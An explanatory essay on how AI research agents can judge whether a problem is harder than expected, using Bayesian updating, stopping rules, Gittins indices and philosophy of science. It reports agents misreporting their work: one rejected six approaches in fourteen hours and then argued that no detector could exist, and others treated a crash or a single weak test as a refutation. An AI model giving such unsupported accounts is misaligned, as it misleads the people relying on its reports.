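# Can AI research agents recognize when a field is harder than expected?

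## What does it mean for research to be harder than expected?

An AI research agent is a system that chooses, runs and interprets experiments or proofs over many steps with little human help. A large language model does the reasoning and writes the code, and the software around it, called a scaffold, provides tools, memory, instructions and a working loop. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (Feng and Liu, 2026) describes a range of ways to do research. At one end, researchers do everything themselves with ordinary software. Further along, they direct agents in plain language and check the results. At the other end is "auto research", in which an agent picks the idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. Nobody reviews each step, so the agent has to work out for itself what a lack of progress means.

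Research is harder than expected when further effort brings less progress than the plan assumed. This judgment compares a forecast with a result, so an error in either can make it wrong. Researchers use "tractability" to mean the progress expected from another unit of effort. A stall is a period of work that brings no progress toward the goal by the measure in use. Low tractability is only one possible cause of a stall.

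An agent that mistakes a hopeless line of work for a slow one wastes compute. An agent that mistakes a botched test for a refutation reports a false negative, which may discourage other people from pursuing a good idea. Feng and Liu observe that a flawed research claim can mislead an entire field, whereas a buggy software prototype wastes an afternoon. These mistakes also matter for larger plans. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that many forecasts of very fast AI progress assume that agents will automate AI research. Anyone who schedules work around such agents needs to know early when a project will take three times as long as planned, or will not work.

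### The research loop

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes one agent's research loop as an explicit algorithm. The agent spent about ten weeks and 2,400 GPU-hours redesigning an image-recognition network. On each pass, it read the log of earlier experiments, proposed a single change with a written reason, edited the code and submitted one training run. When the run finished, it recorded the accuracy and a short interpretation. It kept the change if the accuracy beat the best so far and reverted it otherwise. *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar cycle of eight steps (explore, plan, implement, evaluate, analyze, record, commit, iterate) for both mathematics and machine learning, so an "experiment" may be an attempt at a proof.

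The agent has to judge difficulty at two points in this loop. It has to decide whether a bad result means that the idea failed or only that the run did, and then whether to try another variation, switch to a different approach or stop. The keep-or-revert rule helps with neither decision, because it treats the thirtieth failure in a row exactly like the first. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) argues that in such loops generally, the metric being optimized does not indicate which directions to abandon, and that without some outside source of direction the loop tends to settle into small refinements of the current best design. Safdar and Saadeldin concluded from their logs that the agent had no principled signal that a design space was exhausted. They studied only one run of one agent, but the algorithm itself has no step that checks for exhaustion.

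The gap is wider for some kinds of work than for others. A program can check success on a verifiable task, for instance by measuring how fast a model trains, but judging success on an open-ended task takes expertise. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the open-ended parts of research include choosing which hypotheses to consider, deciding what evidence would settle a question, and recognizing that an approach has failed. Real projects mix both kinds of task, so a program can sometimes score every experiment in a project but not the decision to give up on it.

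### Ten failed detectors

In a hypothetical project, a company asks a research agent to build a detector that flags false statements in a language model's answers. The company supplies a large collection of true statements for training and twenty false ones for testing. An existing tool catches 60% of false statements, and the new detector has to catch more without raising more false alarms. The agent has tried ten approaches, and all have failed. Four things could explain these failures.

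A good idea can appear to fail because of bad luck or a weak test. Suppose one of the ten detectors really catches 70% of false statements. If it is tested on only twenty, it has about a 23% chance of catching twelve or fewer and so looking no better than the old tool. With two hundred, the chance of looking no better is well under 1%. If the ten tests were independent, the chance that ten detectors this good would all look no better than the old tool would be less than one in a million. But tests that share the same twenty statements and scoring code are not independent, so one unlucky sample or one bug can make all ten detectors appear to fail. Before judging any idea, the agent should enlarge the sample and run the scoring code on a case with a known answer.

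Research agents sometimes fail because of their own mistakes. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which asks agents to rediscover published findings, reports that some miss real effects because they run only a handful of samples, stop after writing the script, or introduce bugs that corrupt the data. Others run the experiment properly but overlook the trend. In *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), which uses simulated laboratories, poor use of evidence caused 12 of 16 failed runs by Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on tasks that need experiments. The agent chose a procedure based on a weak early comparison, used up a scarce material before the deciding experiment, or accepted a mechanism without testing it against its rival. Both benchmarks test agents on single tasks.

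Zimmer and colleagues describe a plainer case, in which their agent ran out of memory during an experiment and concluded that the method "doesn't scale". The code was building a large matrix it did not need. Once the agent replaced that step, the method ran and clearly beat the baseline. Their standing instructions to agents include treating a crash as a bug, not as evidence about the idea, and using small-scale runs only to catch bugs. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) likewise separates types of failure when scoring agents. It distinguishes finished but wrong answers from answers the software could not read and runs that crashed, and counts only the wrong answers as evidence about scientific reasoning.

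A field can be harder than expected even when the approach is sound. The ten detectors may use the right method and still be far from the goal, because the method needs fifty times more data or an intermediate result that nobody has yet established. The agent should then keep the approach and change the plan. It should revise its forecast of time and cost, split the goal into parts that can show progress separately, and tell the company, which may decide that the detector is no longer worth the price. If the company stops because of cost, the agent should make clear in its report, for whoever picks up the problem next, that the approach was not shown to be wrong.

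Research can be harder than expected because **the approach is wrong**. For example, all ten detectors may assume that a false statement leaves a readable trace in the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. If there is no such trace, more data and better tuning won't help. The agent should backtrack to its choice of activations and try something else, such as comparing each statement with reference documents. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (Ma, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways agents get this wrong. They keep tuning a fundamentally flawed design, or they make a hard pivot and discard what they learned from the failures.

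**An impossible or badly posed goal.** The company's project may be failing entirely because the company supplied only true statements to learn from. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) studies a mathematical version of this task. In its framework, detection is usually impossible for a detector that learns only from correct statements, but becomes tractable when the detector also gets examples labeled as false. If this result applies to the company's project, an eleventh design will not help, but adding labeled false statements might. In that case, the agent should stop building detectors, explain the obstacle, and propose a goal it can reach.

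Ten failures alone cannot establish that a goal is impossible. That takes an argument that also covers untried designs, and even then the argument holds only for the goal as stated. The same paper suggests a weaker goal for future work, detecting only whether the share of false output exceeds some threshold. To look for such limits early, Zimmer and colleagues have their agents work out the best result that theory allows before implementing a heuristic, and search for counterexamples before attempting a proof.

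A flat curve can come from a bad idea, a bad test or a bug, so Ma and colleagues separate diagnosis from action in a system named SAGE. A run that yields no measurement goes to code repair. When a run yields a disappointing measurement, the language model proposes three to five causes, a separate critic scores them, and a fixed rule selects the response. If a judge is confident that the measurement is valid, the rule can select changes to the method or the experimental design but cannot discard the hypothesis, which protects weak but real effects. SAGE's responses range from accepting the result to replacing the hypothesis, but they do not include concluding that the goal itself is out of reach.

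### Task, approach, problem and field

"It failed" can refer to a task, an approach, a problem or a field. A task is one piece of work with its own end, such as training one classifier and measuring its catch rate. An approach is a way of attacking the question, here by reading internal activations. The problem is the question, here whether any detector can beat the existing tool. The field is a group of related problems with shared methods, here research on making language models truthful.

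A conclusion about one of these levels may not hold at the next. Suppose an agent counts ten ways of building a detector, but eight of them read activations. If those eight fail, the agent has eight failed tasks but evidence against only one approach, and other approaches to the problem could still work.

In Safdar and Saadeldin's network-design run, progress stalled because of the agent's approach, while the problem still had room for improvement. At first the agent mostly adjusted settings, and accuracy on a small image benchmark stuck at about 95.1%. The researchers then gave it access to the literature and permission to change the code more freely, and a network of about the same size reached 96.6%. Several things changed at once, so the run doesn't show which of them helped.

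An agent in the study by Kirgis and colleagues made the opposite mistake. The project was a shadow evaluation, in which researchers grade an agent's work on a question from their own unpublished paper. The agent was asked to build a working detector that warns when the data fed to a model for tables has drifted from what the model can handle. It rejected six approaches in the first fourteen hours and, with 110 hours left, turned to arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the work, called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals that no signal could work.

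Judging that a whole field is harder than expected takes even more evidence than judging a single problem, because the difficulty of one problem is weak evidence about the difficulty of others in the field. It would require attempts at many problems, with several approaches to each, preferably by groups that do not share the same assumptions. A single agent working on a single project has far less evidence than that, and so far, so do the people who study agents. Safdar and Saadeldin followed one project, and Kirgis and colleagues used two research questions.

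### Measuring whether an agent's expectations are right

Testing whether an agent recognizes difficulty requires a record of what it expected. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, ask for the probability that an agent built on a given model will succeed at a task, given the information available at the time. Under this definition, difficulty depends on which agent attempts the task. The same task may have a 20% chance of success with one model and 70% with another, and the right probability can change through Bayesian updating as the work goes on.

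Calibration and discrimination are separate measures of how good such probabilities are. Calibration is how closely the probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 80% of the tasks given an 80% chance of success should succeed. Discrimination is how reliably the cases that succeed get higher probabilities than those that fail.

The Brier score is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome,

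Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the probability stated for task i, and oᵢ is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Medicine uses it as well, and the review *Perioperative risk scores* gives the plain reading: for patients, it is the chance that a random patient who has the event got a higher predicted risk than a random patient who does not. For an agent, the comparison is between a random success and a random failure, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

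Suppose an agent forecasts an 80% chance of success on each of ten tasks, and five succeed. Each success adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each failure adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, so the average squared error is 0.34. An agent that forecasts 50% every time scores 0.25. The difference of 0.09 is the square of the first agent's overconfidence, 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The second agent is perfectly calibrated on these ten tasks, but neither agent discriminates between the tasks that succeed and those that fail, because each gives every task the same forecast.

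| Forecasts on ten tasks, of which five succeed | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 80% on every task | 0.34 | 0.5 |
| 50% on every task | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 95% on the five successes, 85% on the five failures | 0.36 | 1.0 |
| 80% on five tasks (four succeed), 20% on the other five (one succeeds) | 0.16 | 0.8 |

The agent that gives 95% and 85% has the worst Brier score in the table but a perfect ranking. That ranking would be valuable for the detector project because the company could use it to decide which attempts to fund first. Deciding whether to fund any of them would require good calibration. Poor calibration is easier to fix from outside than poor ranking. Someone who knows that an agent's estimates are thirty points too high can subtract thirty points, but no correction of that kind can produce a ranking from ten identical estimates.

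Both measures also need many forecasts with known outcomes. Coding tasks supply hundreds of these, and a program can score each one. The forecast "This approach will not work" is harder to score, because an agent that believes it usually stops trying before the outcome is known. The outcome of a forecast about a whole field may not be known for years.

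## How should an agent's estimate change as attempts fail?

Each failed attempt should change what an agent believes about its approach, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. The agent lists the possible explanations and gives each a prior probability. It multiplies each prior by the chance of seeing this many failures if that explanation were true, then rescales the results to add up to one.

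Suppose an agent is about to try a new approach to a problem. The approach may be easy, with a 20% chance of success on each attempt. It may be hard, with a 2% chance on each attempt. Or it may be wrong, in which case no attempt will succeed. Before starting, the agent assigns these cases probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

An easy approach fails ten times in a row with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107. For a hard approach the probability is 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.817, and for a wrong one it is 1. Multiplying these by the priors gives 0.054 for easy, 0.245 for hard and 0.200 for wrong. These add up to 0.499, and dividing each by that total gives the posterior probabilities in the table's third row.

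| Failures so far | Easy | Hard | Wrong | Chance that the next attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.106 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.060 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.031 |
| 14 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.0199 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.013 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.003 |

Repeated failures lower the odds of "easy" against "hard" much faster than the odds of "hard" against "wrong". An attempt fails 80% of the time if the approach is easy, 98% if it is hard, and always if it is wrong. Each failure therefore multiplies the odds of easy against hard by 0.8/0.98, or about 0.82, so eleven or twelve failures cut those odds tenfold. Each failure multiplies the odds of hard against wrong by 0.98, so a tenfold cut takes about 114 failures.

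After twenty failures, the agent can be confident that the approach is harder than it hoped, but it has learned little about whether the approach is sound. Its view on that still comes mostly from its prior. The agent in the table began with odds of 3 to 2 that the approach was hard rather than wrong, and it ends up at even odds. An agent that began at 4 to 1 would still favor hard by 2.7 to 1 after the same twenty failures. Few projects can run a hundred more attempts to find out, so an agent usually needs evidence other than the number of failures, such as how the attempts failed.

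### When to stop

The agent can decide when to stop without determining whether the approach is sound. Suppose that success is worth the resources used by 50 attempts. Another attempt is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is at least 1/50, or 0.02. That chance is 0.2 times the probability of "easy" plus 0.02 times the probability of "hard". It is 0.022 after the thirteenth failure and just under 0.02 after the fourteenth, so the agent should stop after fourteen failures.

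At that point "hard but right" still has a probability of about one half. The agent stops because the expected gain from another attempt no longer justifies the resources it would use. With a larger prize, the same beliefs would justify more attempts. If success were worth 100, the agent should stop after the 27th failure, and if it were worth 500, after the 129th. Its report should therefore give both the odds and the resources each attempt uses.

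A reader could easily mistake a drug project that stopped for lack of money for one that failed scientifically. In a database of drug programs, Conter and Ion (2025), in *Financing Innovation with Correlated Projects*, found a significant rise in the share of projects that ended explicitly for lack of funding. Anyone who counted those projects as scientific failures would be too pessimistic about the drugs.

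Between ten and twenty failures, the exact stopping point makes little difference. Expected profit is 18.1 if the agent stops after ten failures, 18.7 after fourteen and 18.2 after twenty. It falls to 12.5 if the agent continues to fifty.

This rule looks only one attempt ahead, which is enough here because the chance of success falls with every failure. If the next attempt isn't worthwhile on its own, no later attempt will be either, so planning further ahead can't justify continuing. The textbook chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* calls a problem monotone if, once one-step look-ahead calls for stopping, it will call for stopping at every later stage, whatever happens in between. The chapter proves that one-step look-ahead is optimal for monotone problems with a fixed last stage. The proof works backward from one stage before the end, where stopping is at least as good as continuing,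 so the value of reaching that stage is the reward for stopping there. The same comparison then holds one stage earlier, and so on back to the present.

In some searches, a failed attempt lowers the chance that any attempt will succeed but raises the chance that the next one will. Suppose an agent has a list of ten designs and believes there is an 80% chance that exactly one of them works, with each equally likely to be the one. The first design has an 8% chance. After five failures, the chance that any design works has dropped to 67%, but the chance for the next one has risen to 13% because fewer designs remain. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, call this combination psychologically counterintuitive. It can also mislead an agent that looks only one step ahead. If success is worth $10 and each attempt costs $1, the first attempt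 returns only $0.80 on average, so such an agent would never begin. Yet trying designs until one works or the list runs out earns an average profit of $1.60.

Looking two steps ahead may not be enough either. *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop* (Ross, 1968) gives an example in which an object worth 100 lies in one of two boxes and each search costs 50. No plan of one or two searches is profitable, but a plan of up to three earns about 2 on average. So before an agent applies a simple stopping rule, it should check whether its failures are using up a short list of possible attempts or are draws from a very large pool.

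### When there is a rival approach

An agent can usually move to a rival approach instead of trying again or giving up, and the Gittins index is a way to compare approaches. In *The Gittins Index*, Scully and Terenin (2025) explain an uncertain option's index as the sure payoff at which the agent would be indifferent between taking that payoff now and working on the option for at least one more step. An agent following the index always works on the option with the highest one.

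In the three-explanation example, suppose the agent could take a sure payoff G at any time. One more attempt costs 1 and, with probability p, raises the agent's payoff from G to 50. The agent is indifferent when p × (50 − G) = 1, so

G = 50 − 1/p.

The approach's index starts at about 40.6 and drops to 18.1 after ten failures. After the fourteenth, it falls just below zero, the value of giving up. The earlier stopping rule is therefore the special case in which the agent has no better alternative than giving up.

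If a rival approach is known to succeed on 5% of attempts, its index is 50 − 20 = 30, and the agent should switch to it after the seventh failure. A different rival might need fifteen steps of building tools, after which each attempt has a 10% chance of success. Succeeding with it takes 15 + 10 = 25 steps on average, so its index is 50 − 25 = 25, and the agent should switch after the ninth failure. An agent that looked only one step ahead would never choose this rival, because the first step of building tools cannot succeed.

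One-step look-ahead can also pick the wrong option when both offer an immediate chance of a gain. Scully and Terenin use boxes that each cost 1 to open. The agent has 10 in hand and keeps only the larger of that and the best prize it finds. The first box holds 14 with probability 1/2, the second holds 18 with probability 1/5, and each is otherwise empty. The first box has the larger expected gain if the agent may open only one, so one-step look-ahead opens it first. But starting with the second box is worth 11.4 on average, against 11.3 for starting with the first, because the agent can still open the first box if the second is empty. The indices are 12 for the first box and 13 for the second, so they correctly put the second box first.

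The index also includes the value of what an agent might still learn. Weber's *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, whose examples include dividing time among open research problems, compares a drug that has worked in 2 of 5 trials with one that has worked in 6 of 13. Their estimated success rates are 43% and 47%, but the less tested drug has the slightly higher index (0.5163 against 0.5156) when each later success counts for 10% less than the one before. Its true rate is less certain, so it has more room to turn out better, and the agent can drop it if it does not. An approach with few failures can therefore be the better one to try next, even when its estimated chance of success is a little lower.

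The theorem behind the index applies only when work on one option reveals nothing about the others, which is often untrue in research. If two approaches rely on the same doubtful idea, the failure of one should lower the agent's estimate of the other, but if exactly one of several approaches can work, the failure of one should raise the agent's estimates of the rest. Ross solves a version of the second case, in which an object is hidden in one of several boxes and a search may overlook it. When the prize is the same in every box, the agent should either stop or search the box with the greatest chance of immediate success per unit of cost. This holds even if the object may be in a box where no search can find it, which corresponds to every available approach being wrong. Scully and Terenin report that the index often performs well even when the options are dependent and it is no longer guaranteed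 to be optimal.

In some models, giving up is never optimal. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (Benkert and Letina, 2024) describes a researcher who chooses in each period which of several different projects to fund, where at most one can succeed. If the search is worth starting at all, the researcher should continue until the innovation is found, even though it may never be. A stopping point like the fourteenth failure therefore depends on particular assumptions about the available attempts, and an agent should state those assumptions when it decides to quit.

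### What a weak test is worth

The calculations so far assume that the agent recognizes a success when it has one. Real tests miss some. The power of a test is the chance that it detects an effect that really exists, and its false positive rate is the chance that it reports an effect that does not. Suppose that an agent thinks an idea is as likely to work as not, and tests it with a false positive rate of 5%. If the test finds nothing, the probability that the idea works becomes

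(1 − power) / ((1 − power) + 0.95).

If an agent starts at 50%, a null result from a test with a power of 0.3 lowers its estimate to 0.7/1.65, or 42%, which is little reason to abandon the hypothesis. A null result from a test with a power of 0.9 lowers it to 0.1/1.05, or about 10%. It would take seven or eight independent null results from the weaker test to lower the estimate as much as one from the stronger test.

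The detector project shows where such numbers come from. Its old tool catches 60% of false statements, and the new detector really catches 70%. With twenty test statements, the agent could accept any detector that catches more than twelve, but a detector no better than the old tool would pass that test 42% of the time. Requiring at least sixteen catches lowers that rate to about 5%, but the better detector then passes only 24% of the time. With two hundred statements and a minimum of 132 catches, the false positive rate is still about 5%, and the better detector passes about 90% of the time. An agent that drops an idea after one null result on twenty statements, as some do, is acting on very little evidence.

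Weak tests also slow the three-way update. Suppose the agent recognizes only 30% of its successful attempts. An easy approach then produces a visible success on 6% of attempts instead of 20%, and a hard one on 0.6%. After ten apparent failures, the probability of "easy" is still 36%, compared with 11% if the test catches every success.

### Ten variants of one idea

The rule for ten failures multiplied 0.8 by itself ten times, which is correct only if one attempt's result doesn't help predict the next once the agent knows whether the approach is easy, hard or wrong. Ten variants of one idea usually don't meet this condition. The ten detectors didn't, because they shared test statements and scoring code.

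Suppose there is a 30% chance that some shared flaw makes every variant fail, even if the approach is easy. The probability of ten failures under "easy" is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.107, or about 0.375, instead of 0.107. If the same flaw could affect a hard approach, the posteriors after ten failures are 0.29 for easy, 0.40 for hard and 0.31 for wrong. Trying more variants hardly helps. The probability of "easy" never falls below about 26%, because the shared flaw would make a thousand variants fail as surely as ten. One attempt with new data and separately written code could be more informative than all the further variants.

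Drug development offers some evidence that failures of similar approaches across a field are correlated. Conter and Ion found that drug programs increasingly cluster on the same biological targets and their approval outcomes have become more correlated as a result. In the newsletter *Rough Diamonds*, Constantin reports that drugs sharing a mechanism with earlier clinical failures are more likely to fail. The first failure against a target lowers expectations for the next drug aimed at it, so later failures are less surprising and add less information.

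The worse an attempt fails, the farther from it the next one should be. *Rediscovery* (Banchio and Malladi, 2025) models a searcher who chooses among designs arranged along a line and knows that some design reaches a target quality of 1. Quality changes by at most L per unit of distance, so similar designs have similar quality. If the searcher tries a design and finds quality z, no design within a distance of (1 − z)/L can reach the target. With L = 4 on a line of length 1, a result of 0.8 rules out designs within 0.05 on either side, while a result of 0.2 rules out designs within 0.2.

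Banchio and Malladi also show that the right response to a bad result depends on whether a solution is known to exist. In original research, a bad result can be a reason to stop, since perhaps no approach works. When someone has already succeeded, it is a reason to try a sufficiently different approach and to hold out for a better result before settling. Agents doing FIRE-Bench's rediscovery tasks are in this second situation, so persistence that helps them there may be a mistake on an open problem.

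### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

The three-explanation example assumes that the agent can put numbers on "easy" and "hard". For many research problems, nobody knows the difficulty even to within a factor of ten. Owen Cotton-Barratt proposes a simple model for such cases. A problem has a difficulty D, the amount of effort that solves it completely, and any smaller amount achieves nothing. The model is for problems where no tenfold range of effort has more than roughly a 30% chance of containing D. It then treats D as log-uniform between a lowest plausible value x and a highest plausible value y, which means that every doubling of effort within that range has the same prior chance of containing the solution. The chance of success by the time the agent has spent z is

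ln(z/x) / ln(y/x),

and if z has brought no success, the chance that one more small unit of effort succeeds is

1 / (z × ln(y/z)).

Suppose the detector could take anywhere from 10 to 10,000 GPU-hours. Under the model, the chance of success within the first 100 hours is one in three. If those hours fail, the next 100 have a 15% chance. After 1,000 hours without success, another 100 have only a 4% chance. The chance of success per further hour is roughly inversely proportional to the hours already spent, though it falls somewhat more slowly than that.

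Under other priors, the chance of success also falls roughly in inverse proportion to the effort already spent. Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. Under it, the next unit of effort has an α/z chance of success, where α sets how quickly the distribution thins out. If the agent assumes that every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, a formula in Weber's slides gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance of success after n failures. This shared pattern does not determine when the agent should stop. If success is worth 50 attempts and the difficulty could be anywhere between 1 and 10,000 attempts, the agent should stop after the seventh failure under the log-uniform model, which is half as many failures as in the earlier example.

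A log-uniform prior also affects how much additional effort is worth. The forum essay *beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out that wide uncertainty lowers the chance that any particular addition will be decisive. Suppose a project is going to spend 300 hours on a problem and someone offers 300 more. If the agent is sure the problem takes 400 hours, the extra hours seem certain to solve it. If the difficulty is log-uniform between 100 and 1,000 hours, the extra hours raise the chance of success by 30 percentage points, and if it is log-uniform between 10 and 10,000 hours, by only 10.

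Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) reaches a related result for uncertainty about the chance of success. The essay is about humanity's long-term prospects, but its model is general. In the model, each unit of effort shifts the log-odds of success by a fixed amount, so effort matters most when the chance is near one half. If an agent knows that the chance is 50%, a little more effort helps about five times as much as it would if the chance were equally likely to be 5% or 95%, even though the average chance is the same. In the second case, the outcome is nearly settled, and learning which outcome is likely may be worth more than additional effort.

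The log-uniform model has limits, some of which Cotton-Barratt describes. If a project includes a long routine part, such as 1,000 hours of data collection, the agent knows it can't succeed until that part is done. If a slow but certain method exists, success is especially likely at the point when that method would finish. Agents can also often see that a solution is not close, whatever probability the formula gives for the next hour. Both the log-uniform and the Pareto versions assume that the problem can be solved. An agent can correct this by assigning some probability to the problem being impossible. If that probability starts at 20% in the GPU-hours example, it rises to 43% after 1,000 hours without success.

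Other critics question the starting assumption. Readers discussing Cotton-Barratt's essay *how to treat problems of unknown difficulty* asked why difficulty should follow a Pareto distribution, and whether any set of solved problems supports it. The essay *better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* objects that explanations of diminishing returns often begin by assuming that the promise of different lines of inquiry ranges over many orders of magnitude, which is close to assuming the conclusion. It suggests that the same pattern could instead come from searching a branching tree of options. The number of branches multiplies at each level, so if each extra level of depth brings the same gain, an agent must multiply its effort for each gain. Despite these objections, an agent that knows almost nothing about a problem can still use the model as a starting point, but should replace it with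 real information about the problem.

Cotton-Barratt argues that a similar pattern should appear in the actual record of progress across whole fields. Suppose a field contains many problems, their difficulties span several orders of magnitude, their benefits are unrelated to difficulty, and no single discovery dwarfs the rest. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, each doubling of total effort yields roughly the same benefit, so the return on the next unit of effort halves each time total effort doubles. In one of Cotton-Barratt's simulated fields, researchers work on 100 equally valuable problems in parallel, and each problem is 5% harder than the one before. After 1,000 units of effort they have solved 58, and the return on further effort is about a quarter of what it was after 200 units, compared with the fifth predicted by this logarithmic rule. The rule is less reliable near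 the beginning and end of a field.

An agent should expect progress in such a field to slow somewhat, so slowing alone does not show that the field is harder than expected. To show that, the return on effort would have to fall clearly faster than this baseline, for instance by much more than half when total effort doubles. This argument is theoretical, and the baseline for a particular field depends on how its problems are distributed.

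## What separates a wrong approach from a problem that is merely hard?

Counting failures does little to separate a hard problem from a wrong approach, partly because each failed attempt tests several assumptions at once. The physicist Pierre Duhem made this point in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). A physicist derives a prediction from a hypothesis together with assumptions about the instruments, the calculations and the rest of physics. If the prediction fails, at least one of these is false, but the experiment does not show which. The philosopher W. V. Quine went further in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), arguing that people can keep any belief, whatever they observe, if they change enough of their other beliefs. Philosophers call the difficulty of identifying the false assumption the Duhem-Quine problem.

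The agent building a detector of false statements faces this problem whenever a design fails. Its approach assumes that false statements leave a trace in the model's activations, and the rest of its setup assumes that the labels are right and the scoring code works. Suppose the agent gives the approach a 70% chance of being sound and the setup an 80% chance, treats the two as independent, and expects success if both are sound and failure otherwise. The chance of failure is then 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. After one failure, the chance that the approach is sound drops to (0.7 × 0.2)/0.44, or 32%, and the chance that the setup is sound drops to (0.8 × 0.3)/0.44, or 55%. If the agent had first checked the setup until it was 99% sure of it, the same failure would have lowered the chance that the approach is sound to about 2%.

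The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier twice tried to explain why a planet strayed from its predicted orbit. He attributed Uranus's deviation to an unseen planet rather than to an error in Newton's theory of gravity, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of the place Le Verrier had calculated. Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, so in 1859 Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. Astronomers looked for it for decades, but it does not exist. Newton's theory was wrong about Mercury's orbit, and Einstein's general relativity explained the discrepancy in 1915. Le Verrier had good reason to try the same explanation again, and he could not tell from the orbits alone that it would fail.

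### Kuhn, Lakatos and Laudan

Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) argued that scientists usually work within a shared framework, or paradigm, and treat unsolved problems as puzzles. When they can't solve a puzzle, they blame the person working on it before they blame the framework. Kuhn thought this patience was often justified. For sixty years, physicists calculated that the point of the Moon's closest approach to Earth should move only half as fast as it does. Some proposed changing the law of gravity, but in 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the error was in the mathematics.

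Kuhn did not treat a single anomaly as a reason to abandon a framework, because every framework has some, and he did not say how many would be too many. A crisis may begin when an anomaly touches the framework's basic assumptions, blocks work that people need, or remains unresolved after long effort by the field's best researchers. Competing versions of the theory then multiply, and researchers begin to argue about fundamentals. Even in a crisis, scientists give up a framework only when they have another one to adopt. An agent could check its own log for a similar multiplication of versions, in which each new design needs its own special assumptions.

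Imre Lakatos offered a more specific test in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970). A research programme has a hard core of assumptions that its researchers have decided to keep, and a protective belt of other assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. Lakatos judged the adjustments as a series. A programme is progressive if its adjustments predict new facts and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if they only explain failures after the fact. Proposing the existence of Neptune was a progressive adjustment because it predicted where a new planet would be, and astronomers found it there. Proposing Vulcan also led to a prediction, but observation never confirmed it.

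In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), Larry Laudan judged research traditions by the problems they solve, weighted by importance, minus the anomalies and conceptual difficulties they create. He argued that scientists should accept the tradition that has solved the most so far, but can reasonably pursue one that is solving problems faster, even if they do not yet believe it. Suppose one detector has caught 60% of false statements for a month, while a newer design has gone from 30% to 45% in a week. The agent should recommend the older detector to the company and spend its own time on the newer one.

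### Feyerabend's objection

Paul Feyerabend argued in *Consolations for the Specialist* (1970) and *Against Method* (1975) that scientists can't use Lakatos's test to decide when to abandon a research programme. The test has practical force only with a time limit, he wrote, and any limit would be arbitrary. A degenerating programme may recover if its supporters wait a little longer, and they can make the same argument however long they have already waited. Atomism and the idea that the Earth moves were both revived after most scholars had long considered them refuted.

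Lakatos accepted much of this. In *History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions* (1971), he allowed that a scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating programme if they admit how badly it is doing, but that journals and funders may then refuse to support it. Feyerabend replied that a standard which permits both staying and leaving gives no guidance. Alan Musgrave answered in *Method or Madness?* (1976) that the standard can guide a community even if it does not bind any one member. In his view, most researchers should work on progressive programmes while a few continue with degenerating ones.

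Feyerabend was right that a record of failures is not enough to determine when to stop. An agent has to base that decision on the value of success, the resources each attempt takes and the available alternatives, as in the stopping calculations above. Musgrave's advice is also easier to follow when one organization runs many agents. A company with a hundred agents can leave three on a degenerating approach and assign the rest elsewhere, without having to choose a single approach as it would with one agent.

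### Signs an agent can check

A positive control is a test on a case where the right answer is known. The agent could add an artificial marker to the activations for some statements and see whether its detector finds the marker. If it doesn't, the setup is broken and the ten earlier failures are almost no evidence about the approach. This check should come first because the others also depend on a working setup. But if the marker is much stronger than the real signal would be, the detector may find the marker and still be too weak to find the real signal.

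Next, the agent can try easier versions of the problem. If a detector works on statements about capital cities but not on medical claims, the basic idea may be sound but hard to extend. If it passes a positive control but fails even on capital cities, the idea is more doubtful. But an easier version may leave out what makes the original hard, or the detector may rely on a shortcut, such as rarer words in the false statements about capitals. An agent can then make progress on easy versions indefinitely without getting closer to the goal.

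Measuring how results improve with scale can show how many more resources further progress would take. Suppose a detector catches 52% of false statements with a quarter of its training data, 56% with half and 60% with all of it. Each doubling adds four points. If the trend continues, reaching 70% will take two and a half more doublings, or nearly six times as much data, so the approach works but needs far more data. A flat line would suggest that more data will not help. With only twenty test statements, however, each percentage has a standard error of about eleven points, enough to hide the trend or create a false one. A flat line can also mislead because some solutions bring no measurable gain until they are complete.

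An agent can check whether its failures share a cause by comparing the cases its designs get wrong. Suppose two detectors that read a model's activations each miss 80 of 200 false statements. If their errors were independent, they would share about 32 misses. If they share 75, the two designs probably have a common weakness, or those statements are unusually difficult. The agent can then try a different kind of detector on those 75, such as one that checks statements against reference documents. If the new detector catches most of them, reading activations is probably the weak point. If it also fails, the statements may be hard for every method, or their labels may be wrong.

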